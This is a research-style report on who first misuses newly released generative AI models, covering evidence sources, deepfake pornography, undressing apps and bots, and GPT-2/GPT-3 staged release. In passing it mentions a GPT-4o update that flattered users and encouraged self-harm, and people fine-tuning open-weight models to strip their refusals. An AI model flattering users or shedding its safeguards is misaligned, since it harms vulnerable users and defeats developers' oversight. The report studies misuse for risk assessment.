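# Who first misuses newly released generative AI models

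## What counts as first misuse, and who can see it

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Developers train them by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output resembles the training material. Most people use these models for ordinary purposes, but some use them to fake nude pictures of a classmate, imitate a relative's voice on the phone and ask for money, write propaganda, or break into computers. The first misuse of a new model is the first time someone uses it for a purpose like these.

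Who first misuses a new model matters because developers decide before release who may have it and which safeguards to include, and they base those decisions on a guess about who will cause trouble. A filter that stops a bored teenager may hardly slow an intelligence service, and keeping a model out of a hostile country does nothing to stop the teenager. Checking such guesses against events requires defining "misuse" and "first". It also requires knowing who was in a position to notice, because some misusers want an audience and others work hard to avoid one.

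### Models, misuse and threat models

Misuse means deliberately using a model in ways that harm or may harm others, such as having a chatbot forge a doctor's letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, separates misuse from malfunctions and systemic risks. In a malfunction, a system fails or behaves harmfully without anyone intending it, as when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice. Systemic risks come with wide adoption and include effects on jobs.

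A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor their requests, block some of them and ban accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download it, run it privately and alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning gives the model a new subject, style or behaviour, and can also stop it from refusing harmful requests.

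A developer can undo the release of a hosted model but not of an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from a single site.

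A threat model is a developer's or government's written description of who might misuse a system, for what purpose, and with what skill and resources. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft U.S. government guideline from the AI Safety Institute, uses the term "threat profile", which has four parts: the harmful task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. The draft treats a criminal organisation and a nation state that exploit the same capability as separate profiles because they would do different things with it. It also tells developers to assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. A related term, uplift, means how much more harm a given actor can do with the model than without it.

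### Five kinds of actor

A lone hobbyist acts from curiosity, sexual interest, spite or a wish for attention, with no organisation or business behind them. One example is a pupil who puts a classmate's photograph through an undressing service (an app, site or chat bot that turns an ordinary picture into a fake nude). Schools have reported such cases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most of the targets are girls.

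An online community is a forum, chat group or model-sharing site whose members swap tools, advice and results. People who fine-tune text models until the models stop refusing requests, and post the altered models for others to download, behave like such a community. Casper and colleagues put the number of these models in the thousands.

A commercial operator runs an open or half-open business that sells misuse or earns from it, like the owner of the undressing service that the pupil used. A criminal group uses a model for fraud, extortion, intrusion or other crime for gain, like the scammers who clone an executive's voice and talk an employee into a bank transfer. The boundary between the two depends partly on local law, but fraud gangs, unlike commercial operators, generally don't advertise.

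A state actor is a government body or a group working for one. The news site CyberScoop described a "Russian-aligned" espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations in its coverage of a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic. The term "aligned" leaves open whether the hackers are government employees.

People can move between these categories or fit several at once. A hobbyist who makes fake videos for fun becomes a commercial operator once he accepts twenty dollars for a request. A consultant who fakes a rival's voice for a paying campaign is a commercial operator with a political purpose, and if the client is a government, he also works for a state. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese influence operation that is harder to classify. It used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles against the United States, and mainstream Latin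 American outlets published them under bylines that credited an individual and sometimes a Chinese company. CyberScoop also mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry", a workshop for turning software flaws into means of attack. From that description alone, they could be hobbyists, sellers or suppliers to a government.

The least bad rule is to classify people by what they were doing when the misuse happened, and to note any second class beside the first. Under this rule, the hobbyist who later charged money counts as a hobbyist for his first video.

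### Four meanings of "first"

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a voice-cloning model on 1 March. That evening a student tries to clone a hated teacher's voice, gets garbled audio, and gives up. On 3 March a member of an audio forum posts a fake speech in which a long-dead dictator praises a massacre, and other members copy the method. On 20 April a retired man tells the police that he sent his savings to a caller who sounded like his son; a fraud gang had made the call. In September a telephone marketing firm starts making 50,000 calls a day in which cloned voices of local doctors recommend a useless pill.

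The student made the first attempt, the forum member made the first public artefact, the gang produced the first identified victim, and the marketing firm was the first to misuse the model at scale. Depending on the definition, it would be right to name a lone hobbyist, an online community, a criminal group or a commercial operator as the first misuser. A state unit could have been using the model undetected since 2 March, and observers would still give the same answers.

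Some of the four dates are also easier to establish than others. Only the student knows about the attempt. If the model had been hosted, the developer might have a log of it, but outsiders could not read that log. The forum post carries its own date, which is one reason histories tend to begin with artefacts. A victim can be identified only if someone realises what has happened and is willing to talk about it. The date for scale depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. A historian who sets it at a thousand calls a day may arrive at a different firm from one who sets it at fifty thousand.

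The first documented misuse of a model is therefore whichever of these events has the earliest date on public record, so the term covers different kinds of events. The interval from release to misuse also depends on which release date is used, because many models are released in stages, such as a closed test, then a paid service, then public weights.

### Possible, effective, observed

Some predictions about misuse are much better supported than others. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts them into three stages, which are plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful thing at all, even once. Performance is how well, reliably and cheaply it does so compared with the alternatives. Observed use is whether people use it for that purpose in the real world.

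One of their illustrations is a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Politicians and journalists took notice, but the exercise showed only plausibility, because no one had compared the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that measured the difference had less clear results. To illustrate performance, the two authors cite a field experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often, so a fake letter-writing campaign would probably get replies. Experiments of this design cannot show whether any lobbyist or foreign service wants to run such a campaign, and researchers cannot ethically give a new model to a Russian propaganda agency to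 see what it does.

Actual misusers become visible only at the stage of observed use. Goldstein and Sastry break that stage into application (what exactly someone did), actor (who did it) and frequency (how often). Any of the three can surprise the people who wrote the threat model. Analysts may expect terrorists to ask a chatbot for new chemicals, but find that terrorists use it to plan travel and timing, or that the people asking about chemicals work for a government with few chemists. One source of such errors is mirroring, the assumption that an adversary will do what the analyst would do in the same position. Goldstein and Sastry give an example from the 1980s, when US government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. The threat that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

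Before a release, a developer can test what a model does but has to guess who will misuse it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to draw on evidence from similar models already in use. This is sensible, but if the record of those earlier models omits a class of actor, the next threat model may omit it too.

### What each kind of evidence misses

Forum monitoring is the most direct method. Researchers and journalists read the places where people trade tools and show off results, and sometimes obtain leaked chat logs or interview the people involved. This can reveal details that technical traces don't contain. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of CNN's Clarissa Ward, who found that the employees of a Ghanaian disinformation-for-hire operation worked from phones and shared a rent-free apartment. Forum posts also have timestamps, which help establish when misuse occurred. But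 people post to get help, customers or praise, so monitoring can miss actors with their own engineers, who need none of these. A claim of misuse also isn't proof, since a seller who advertises a criminal chatbot may be cheating the buyers.

Developers' ban records are almost the only evidence that can reveal failed attempts at misuse, because developers can see the requests themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how staff find suspicious activity through detection tools, partners and public sources, investigate it, attribute it "where the evidence allows", and ban the accounts. But Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated actors may choose open models or other providers so that Anthropic can't see them. *Underwriting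 the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that the number of banned accounts reflects how much a company invests in looking for misuse, and that the criteria for a ban can change over time. As Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024, no outside party yet verifies that the companies catch what they set out to catch.

Publication is also slow. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A case from the start of that period could have been made public nine months later, and the date given may be that of the ban, some time after the misuse began.

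The developer of an open-weight model has no log of its use, because requests don't pass through the developer's computers after the model is downloaded. There is also no account to ban. A company that rents out access to the model may keep its own logs, but someone who runs it at home creates none that anyone else can read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this "unmonitorable misuse". Comparisons with hosted models can therefore mislead. The public record of misuse can begin with the attempt for a hosted model, if the developer chooses to publish it, but usually has to begin with the artefact or the victim for an open-weight one. A hosted model may seem to attract misuse sooner only because its use was monitored.

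Press reports, and the incident databases that collect them, cover far more ground. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a case must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and get it to a person who reports it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The biases at each filter multiply. If one kind of case has a 90 percent chance of passing each filter and another has a 70 percent chance, 53 percent of the first kind and 12 percent of the second enter the database, a ratio of more than four to one.

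Cases are most likely to be reported when they are sudden, dramatic and novel, and have articulate English-speaking victims. The preference for novelty helps a search for first misuse, because an editor will run the first fake of its kind and ignore the thousandth, but the other preferences hinder it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database, one of the two best-known collections, draws almost exclusively on English-language reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases over-represent large English-speaking AI companies, so misuse of a famous firm's product is more likely to be recorded than misuse of a little-known downloadable model. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), AI use that people deliberately hide, such as at work or at university, is seldom reported even where it is common.

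Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happen to read. The other large collection, run by the OECD, gathers news articles automatically and groups those that appear within four days of one another, so a follow-up article published a month later can be recorded as a separate event with a later date. These collection methods affect any count of cases based on such material, including one by Google researchers in 2024. Compulsory reporting does not yet solve the problem, because the EU's rules send reports on serious incidents to the authorities, which need not publish them, and California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events.

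Police and court files are the best evidence of identity, because prosecutors have to name a person. The defence also has a reason to test the dates. But the files arrive late, and they cover only conduct that the law already forbids, by people the police can reach, after a victim has come forward. Many victims do not come forward, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions embarrassment and fear of further harm as reasons. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026), a study of Britain's compulsory reporting of cyber incidents, cites an estimate that only about 3 percent of them become public. Even a successful technical investigation may identify a computer's address but not the person who used it.

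The last kind of evidence comes from scans of model-sharing sites, where researchers count altered models and small add-on files made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power. Each upload has a date, an account name and often a description that leaves little doubt about its purpose. Scans measure the supply of these files, but not who ran them or what they made with them, and they miss files that people share privately. Download figures can't be used to count misusers either, because researchers who study weak safeguards download the same files as people who want the safeguards removed.

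### An invented tie

Most of these gaps bias the record toward non-state actors. *Wargames as Data* (2023) argues that public data on cyberattacks probably over-represent non-state actors with ready-made tools, because sophisticated state operations are more likely to stay secret. OpenAI had also acknowledged in 2019 that state-level actors are hard to observe. A small calculation shows how much this bias can distort the answer to who came first.

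Suppose a group of hobbyists and a state unit start misusing a new model on the same day. The hobbyists post their results, and an outsider has a 90 percent chance of noticing them the next day. If nobody does, assume the posts disappear permanently. The state unit hides its misuse and has a 5 percent chance of exposure each month. The chance that it is still hidden after *n* months is 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls to one half at about 13.5 months, the median time to exposure.

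The state unit can appear first in the record only if the hobbyists go unnoticed or if it is exposed within the first day, and the chance of exposure that early is less than 0.2 percent. The hobbyists will therefore appear first about 90 percent of the time, even though the two actually tied. That figure would rise above 99 percent if the hobbyists' posts stayed up and had a new 90 percent chance of being discovered each day. A historian writing one year after the release would have a 54 percent chance of finding no sign of the state unit.

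If the state unit starts *m* months before the hobbyists, the hobbyists still come first in the record with a probability of about 0.9 × 0.95 to the power *m*. At six months that is 66 percent, so the recorded order is wrong about two times in three. The state unit would need to start about eleven and a half months earlier for the record to be as likely to show it first as to show the hobbyists first.

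The calculation also shows how much a record that begins with hobbyists should change a reader's view. The probability of such a record is 0.90 if the hobbyists started six months before the state unit, 0.90 if the two started together, and 0.66 if the state unit started six months earlier. The record therefore can't be used to distinguish a six-month hobbyist lead from a tie. A reader who initially thought a six-month lead equally likely for either group should raise the probability of a hobbyist lead only from 50 percent to about 58 percent after seeing this record.

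## 2017–2020: face-swap pornography and the first paid services

The public record of misused generative models begins in autumn 2017, when a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" started posting pornographic clips that appeared to star actresses such as Gal Gadot. He posted them in r/CelebFakes, a discussion forum (or "subreddit") whose members had for years pasted the faces of famous women onto photographs of porn performers. He used a neural network to do the same in video. The journalist Samantha Cole later wrote in Vice that he had told her he was just a programmer with an interest in machine learning.

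He developed the face-swap model himself rather than misusing one that someone else had released. According to *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018), the method had appeared in no academic publication, and its first purpose was pornography. The interval from release to misuse was therefore zero. If one counts instead from the release of the open software libraries that such tools depend on, such as Google's TensorFlow in 2015, the interval is about two years.

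### How the face swap works

The method relies on autoencoders, which are pairs of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. After each attempt, the training program measures how far the rebuilt picture is from the original and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. In the version that Afchar and colleagues describe, a picture of a face is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers, and the encoder compresses it to 1,024. Because the list is a twelfth the size of the picture, the encoder can't just copy the face and has to keep the information that most helps the decoder rebuild it.

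Suppose someone wants to put the face of a woman, B, onto a performer, A. One encoder, E, processes pictures of both women, but each woman has her own decoder, D_A or D_B. The networks are trained so that D_A(E(a)) ≈ a for every picture a of the performer, and D_B(E(b)) ≈ b for every picture b of the other woman. Because both decoders use E's output, E tends to record what changes from one picture to the next, such as lighting, head angle and expression. B's distinctive features hardly change, so her decoder can learn them once and add them to every picture.

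After training, the program swaps the faces by running each frame of the performer through E and passing the result to D_B instead of D_A. The output, D_B(E(a)), is B's face with A's expression and lighting. The program then merges this face into the frame.

The method needed only a large set of ordinary photographs of each woman, without matching poses or labels, so the easiest targets were actresses and, soon after, anyone with many photos on social media. The method could handle only one pair of faces at a time, and the results were often blurry. Encoding a face as a longer list of numbers made the picture sharper, but Afchar and colleagues found that it also let A's features leak into B's face.

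Training a face-swap model took days on an ordinary processor but only hours on a graphics card, which many people already owned for video games. The technology site The Register reported in *FYI* (2018) that an early face-swap program needed only such a card, free software and three to four gigabytes of disk space. The open libraries already included the general training code, so a hobbyist had to write only the part specific to faces.

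According to the survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020), the original face-swap network did not use adversarial training, in which one network makes fakes and a second tries to detect them. Several of the open tools that followed were built on the original network's code. Newspapers often traced the method to generative adversarial networks, which are trained this way, and some later face-swap tools did use them.

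### From one poster to a forum

Accounts differ on who founded the subreddit r/deepfakes. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by the Amsterdam company Deeptrace, says the user "deepfakes" founded it himself on 2 November 2017, a date Timothy Anderson of Stanford University also gives. Motherboard, the Vice technology section where Cole worked, wrote in *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) that his fans created it after Motherboard discovered him in December. The earlier date is more likely, because The Register described the forum as two months old in late January. If he did found it, he was already trying to attract others who shared his interest before any journalist had heard of him.

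Motherboard published its first report on 11 December 2017, 39 days after the earlier date of 2 November, so even a hobbyist who posts openly can go unnoticed by outsiders for more than a month.

In January 2018, the lead passed from one programmer to a community. Another Reddit user, "deepfakeapp", packaged the method as FakeApp, a Windows program that required no coding. The developer told The Register that the aim was to reach people without a technical background. The Register thought the two users had worked together to some degree, but The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018) reported that they had no connection. The original programmer no longer mattered much. He stopped answering Cole's messages, while forum members helped newcomers solve problems and posted their own failures for others to learn from. According to Stylist's *We should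 all celebrate the deletion of 'Deepfake' celebrity porn videos*, people reportedly downloaded FakeApp more than 100,000 times.

The Next Web reported that the forum had 15,000 members on 25 January, and thirteen days later it had close to 90,000. FakeApp and heavy press coverage both arrived in those weeks, so nobody can say how much each contributed to this sixfold growth. Many of the new subscribers probably just watched videos rather than making them.

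The targets also changed quickly. By 26 January, according to Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018), people were making videos of women they knew, using photographs from social media accounts. The Next Web had just described two early political fakes from the same forum. One combined the face of Argentina's president with footage of Hitler, and the other put a member of Catalonia's parliament into a pornographic video.

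Platforms then began to remove deepfakes, mostly after journalists had contacted them. The chat service Discord closed a deepfake group on 26 January, reportedly after Business Insider contacted the company (Sophos News, 2018). The image host Gfycat began deleting clips on 31 January, and Twitter and Pornhub announced bans within days. Reddit closed r/deepfakes and the much older r/CelebFakes on 7 February, but left up a forum about FakeApp that carried no pornography.

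Members had started looking for other places to gather before the Reddit ban. They moved to other chat groups, to the message boards 8chan and Voat, and to their own websites. Ajder and colleagues found that the earliest website devoted to deepfake pornography was registered in February 2018, the month of the ban. The best-known site, MrDeepFakes, lasted until 2025.

### Requests, adverts and prices

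Unlike subreddits, deepfake websites had running costs, but their owners could sell advertising. *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a ten-month-old deepfake site whose owner claimed more than 20,000 visitors a day and a modest profit from adverts. The site also had a busy forum for personal requests. Several people who made videos to order told the Post that the going rate was about $20.

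One man requested a video of a woman in her forties with no public profile. He supplied 491 photographs of her face, many from her Facebook page, and offered to pay for good work. A team of makers delivered the video in two days. The woman learned of it because a reporter traced her through a reverse image search. By the time she tried to find the requester, his account had vanished. Another maker, a 26-year-old American, told the Post that he turned down personal requests because the videos could spread through a school or workplace and scar someone's life.

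The shift from community to business happened during 2018, but it has no exact date. The people involved were often still hobbyists who sold face swaps when somebody offered money. By the summer of 2019, the shift was clear. Ajder and colleagues found online businesses that sold custom face swaps for as little as $2.99 a video, and freelancers who asked $30.

Some makers can't be classified. In April 2018, a source alerted the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub to a pornographic video with her face in it. Thousands of people were sharing it on Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, sometimes with rape threats or her home address. The police refused to file a report. Published accounts don't establish whether the video's maker was a spiteful individual or part of an organised campaign.

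### Deeptrace's count

In the best-known measurement of this period, published in a 2019 report, Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up 84 percent from 7,964 seven months earlier. It classed 96 percent as pornographic, with 13,254 of these on dedicated deepfake sites and 802 on mainstream pornography sites. The remaining 622 videos were of other kinds.

The staff collected the data in June and July 2019. They searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake", found the dedicated sites through Google and links on forums, and used software to read the title and view count of each video. A keyword search on YouTube returned too many videos about deepfakes, so they counted only channels that specialised in making deepfakes. The figure of 134 million views comes from four of the five largest dedicated sites, because the fifth gave no view counts.

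They also found 20 forums and other communities where people made deepfakes together. Thirteen disclosed how many members they had. The total was 95,791 in one copy of the report and more than 97,000 in Biometric Update's article about its release, *Harmful application of deepfakes 'growing rapidly online'*. Both totals count accounts, so someone with accounts on three forums is counted three times.

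Deeptrace sold software for detecting deepfakes, so it stood to benefit from an alarming total. It withheld the names of the sites to avoid advertising them, which was reasonable, but this meant outsiders couldn't repeat the count. The total also included videos from two of the sites that may not have involved AI.

The choice of search terms matters more for the question of who misuses these models. Someone who makes pornography for fans labels the video a deepfake because the label attracts viewers, while a propagandist or swindler who wants people to believe a video leaves the label off. The count could therefore include a successful political deception only if somebody had already exposed it, and it missed anything people shared in private.

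Even so, the main finding is hard to overturn for public videos. For the pornographic share to fall to 80 percent, Deeptrace must have missed about 2,900 non-pornographic videos, more than four times as many as it found. The growth rate is less certain, since a company that gets better at searching will find more videos even if nobody makes new ones.

Ajder and colleagues also reported that all the people in the pornographic videos were women and that 99 percent worked in entertainment. The 99 percent figure looks weaker on inspection, because they established nationality and profession by looking up names from video titles in Wikidata, a public database that covers well-known people. The woman with 491 photographs has no entry there. Celebrities probably did dominate the dedicated sites, where they drew the most traffic, but this method could hardly have shown otherwise. The *International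 AI Safety Report 2026* still cites Ajder and colleagues' report.

### An app and a bot

DeepNude, an undressing app for Windows and Linux, went on sale on 23 June 2019. It needed only one photograph of a clothed woman and about 30 seconds, whereas a face swap needed a video and hundreds of pictures of the target. The free version covered its output with a large watermark, and a $50 version reduced this to a stamp reading "FAKE", which the buyer could crop out.

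The app's anonymous creator, "Alberto", told Motherboard his story for *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click*. About two years earlier, he had started experimenting out of curiosity with pix2pix, an open-source program for turning one kind of image into another, which Berkeley researchers published in 2017. He trained it on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women. After failed start-ups and money problems, he wondered whether he could earn something from it. He was a lone hobbyist until he put the app on sale and became a commercial operator. With face swaps, a community had come between the programmer and the sellers, but Alberto's account included no such community.

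DeepNude's creator withdrew the app on 27 June, the day after Motherboard's report, as Cole (2019) described in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*. In an advertisement to sell the business, he reported 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users that month, figures he had reason to exaggerate. An anonymous buyer paid $30,000 for the business.

The withdrawal had little effect on supply. Other people repackaged and shared the software, and two new websites offered what they claimed was an improved version, at prices from $1 a photograph to $20 a month. In July a Singapore newspaper reported that a 27-year-old woman had found an undressed version of her photograph in a sex forum, a case that Poynter (2019) linked to the app.

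On 11 July 2019, two weeks after DeepNude disappeared, someone launched an undressing bot on the messaging service Telegram. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), in *Automating Image Abuse*, concluded that it probably ran an open-source copy of DeepNude. The bot's operator kept the software on external servers, so users no longer needed a computer or graphics card. They sent a photograph from a phone and received a fake nude. The service was free, but for about $1.50 a user could buy 12 "coins" to remove watermarks and skip the queue. Seven linked channels offered technical help, chat and places to show off the results.

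By the end of July 2020, users had shared 104,852 of these images in the two busiest channels. The study's summary presents this figure as a number of women, but one woman can appear in several images, and the figure excludes images that users kept to themselves. In a poll on the bot's main channel, 70 percent of respondents said they used it on private individuals and only 16 percent on celebrities. The poll was anonymous and its respondents were self-selected, so it is poor evidence of proportions. However, the researchers' review of the shared images also suggested that users targeted private individuals more often than celebrities, which is plausible because the tool needs only one photograph.

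The study came out on 20 October 2020, more than 15 months after the bot's launch, whereas English-speaking journalists had noticed DeepNude within three days. The operator had made little effort to hide the bot, which had a page on VK, Russia's largest social network. The researchers found more than 380 pages there devoted to explicit deepfake images. About 70 percent of users who answered another poll said they lived in Russia or other former Soviet countries. After the study appeared, Sensity (formerly Deeptrace) reported that Italy's data protection authority had opened an investigation into Telegram.

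The researchers warned that someone could use the images for extortion and drew a diagram of how this might happen, but they could not tell from the channels how often anyone was doing it. On the evidence from 2020, criminal groups' use of undressing software was still a prediction.

### What forecasters had feared

In February 2018, the month Reddit closed the forum, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a long forecast of AI misuse. Its scenarios include a criminal gang in eastern Europe that holds millions of phones and laptops to ransom, a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister, and a government that arrests a man before he can protest. Fabricated video appears as a political weapon that makes heads of state seem to say inflammatory things. The report's summary, general framework and scenarios do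 not mention sexual abuse.

Timing explains some of this. The forecast grew out of a workshop in February 2017, months before the first face-swapped clip, and it presented its scenarios as illustrations. Its general reasoning has also held up well. It predicted that AI would let more people carry out attacks, spread quickly because researchers publish their code, and make attackers bolder by keeping them anonymous and distant from their victims. All three predictions apply to r/deepfakes, although the forecast's own examples involved spies, gangs and police forces.

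*Deep Fakes*, by the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2018), was written after the event and was more accurate. Its subtitle lists privacy before democracy and national security, and Chesney and Citron expected the technology to reach "both sophisticated and unsophisticated actors". In 2019, Citron spoke to reporters about invasions of sexual privacy. The reporters who had looked at the forum itself in January 2018 were the most accurate. The Register warned of revenge pornography and fakes of former partners, and The Next Web warned of fakes of spouses.

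Much of the later coverage focused on politics. Cole complained in Vice that major outlets had rushed past sex and consent to worry about fake news, and Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn* had a subtitle about the threat to democracy. The Rolling Stone article also has a good explanation of why hobbyists came first. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, pointed out that a convincing fake video used to require a government agency or a Hollywood budget, and that now "some guy in his mother's basement" could make one. Governments could already pay for fake videos in 2017, so the new tools helped people who had lacked the money and skill, many of whom wanted pornography.

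By September 2019, Deeptrace had identified two political crises involving supposed deepfakes. In Gabon, opponents of the government decided that a New Year's address by the ailing president was fake, and soldiers cited his odd appearance in the video when they attempted a coup. In Malaysia, a minister's supporters dismissed a sex tape as a fabrication. Experts found no sign of manipulation in either video. The damage came from the suspicion that a video might be fake, which can arise without anyone misusing a generative model.

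By 2019 there was some evidence of misuse outside pornography, though it was thin. An insurer reported a fraud in March 2019 that used an imitated voice. The same spring, a LinkedIn account in the name of "Katie Jones", supposedly a researcher at an American think tank, contacted people around the US government. Its profile picture showed signs of being computer-generated, and experts suspected a foreign intelligence service. The account had 52 connections when LinkedIn removed it in June.

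## 2019–2022: GPT-2, GPT-3 and the propagandists who were expected

In February 2019, fifteen months after the first face-swap videos appeared on Reddit, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Nobody had written a threat model for the face-swap program, because a hobbyist had built it for himself. OpenAI publicly predicted how people might misuse GPT-2, then spent months looking for signs that they had.

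GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it continues in the same style by adding one likely word at a time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that a good sample usually took a few tries, and that about half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit.

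The same announcement listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. It also mentioned political actors who already ran fake accounts and teams of trolls. OpenAI acknowledged that there might be other malicious uses it couldn't yet anticipate. It cited deepfakes as a reason for the public to distrust images, but did not list sexual text among the malicious uses.

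### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and at first published only the smallest. In May it adopted what it called staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models from weakest to strongest and studies the effects of each before publishing the next. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance on withholding the full model.

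| Published | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI called the two smallest models 117M and 345M in its early announcements.) The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of several institutions that studied the larger models before their public release.

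OpenAI intended each stage of the release to inform the next, so looking for misuse was part of the release decision. When it published the 774-million-parameter model in August, it planned to release the largest model in a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August model could change the plan.

In November, OpenAI justified publishing the fourth model partly because its credibility score was only 0.19 points higher than the third's. This argument from marginal risk depends on the baseline, since the rise from the May model is 0.84 points. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can approve many small increases in risk without ever deciding whether the total is acceptable.

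### Three tiers of malicious actor

During the staged release, OpenAI sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. People in the lowest tier had little of either and might be ideologically motivated or just curious. OpenAI expected their misuse to be crude but thought it could still do harm, and gave the example of Twitter users who had taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist and sexist remarks. People in the middle tier could program reasonably well and might build a malicious product, such as a tool for filling the web with spam. The top tier was advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state. OpenAI thought these groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe.

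The tiers correspond roughly to this report's lone hobbyists, its commercial operators and criminals, and its state actors. OpenAI named money, politics and a wish to cause chaos as possible motives at every tier. It did not name sexual interest, which had driven nearly all the public misuse of face swaps. The tiers also had no obvious place for the ordinary customers of a legitimate product.

OpenAI then watched online forums where people discussed disinformation and similar abuse. It found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The talk had followed press coverage and had declined by May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI concluded that the threat from the lower tiers was less immediate than it had thought.

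The link with press coverage is awkward for OpenAI because its own announcement set off much of that coverage. According to The Gradient's *OpenAI*, the decision to withhold the model produced a flurry of articles about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". A public warning about misuse can also alert people to a model they would not otherwise have heard of, and this may have prompted some of the talk that OpenAI recorded.

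### GPT-3 and the extremists

OpenAI followed GPT-2 with the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. From June, it offered selected developers and researchers access to GPT-3 as a hosted model, but did not release the weights.

By then OpenAI had spent more than a year monitoring forums devoted to misinformation, malware and computer fraud. It had seen a good deal of discussion of misuse in spring 2019, but fewer experiments since then and no successful deployments. State groups don't discuss their operations in the open, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had noticed no change in the operations that stood to gain from language models. They thought the models might not yet be worth a serious investment, because nobody had shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text.

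OpenAI also offered an economic explanation. Suppose 1 percent of a propaganda bot's posts are nonsense. Somebody has to read all 10,000 posts in a batch to find the 100 or so bad ones. The bot saves people from writing the posts, but they still have to check them, which limits how far the operation can grow. OpenAI expected malicious actors to take more interest once models became reliable enough.

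Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism were more worried. In 2019 they had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist and anarchist propaganda. For the white supremacist version, they trained the model on manifestos by mass shooters. The training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, which they chose to match the resources of a group without state backing. The output was convincing, but it all sounded like a manifesto, and a model trained for one ideology could not easily switch to another.

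GPT-3 removed most of that work. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, reported that the model could imitate extremist writing from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. It could do so in several formats, including a forum discussion with many participants. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and were more concerned about an unregulated copy of the model. They wrote that successful weaponisation was likely without safeguards.

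This was good evidence about the skill needed to produce such text, but much weaker evidence about radicalisation, because McGuffie and Newhouse judged the samples themselves, as specialists, and did not measure their effect on readers. To limit cherry-picking, they took each published sample from the first or second attempt. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, the work showed plausibility and some performance. The only people known to have used the model for extremist text in these tests were counter-terrorism researchers, and OpenAI had given them access for that purpose.

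### A thousand comments to Medicaid

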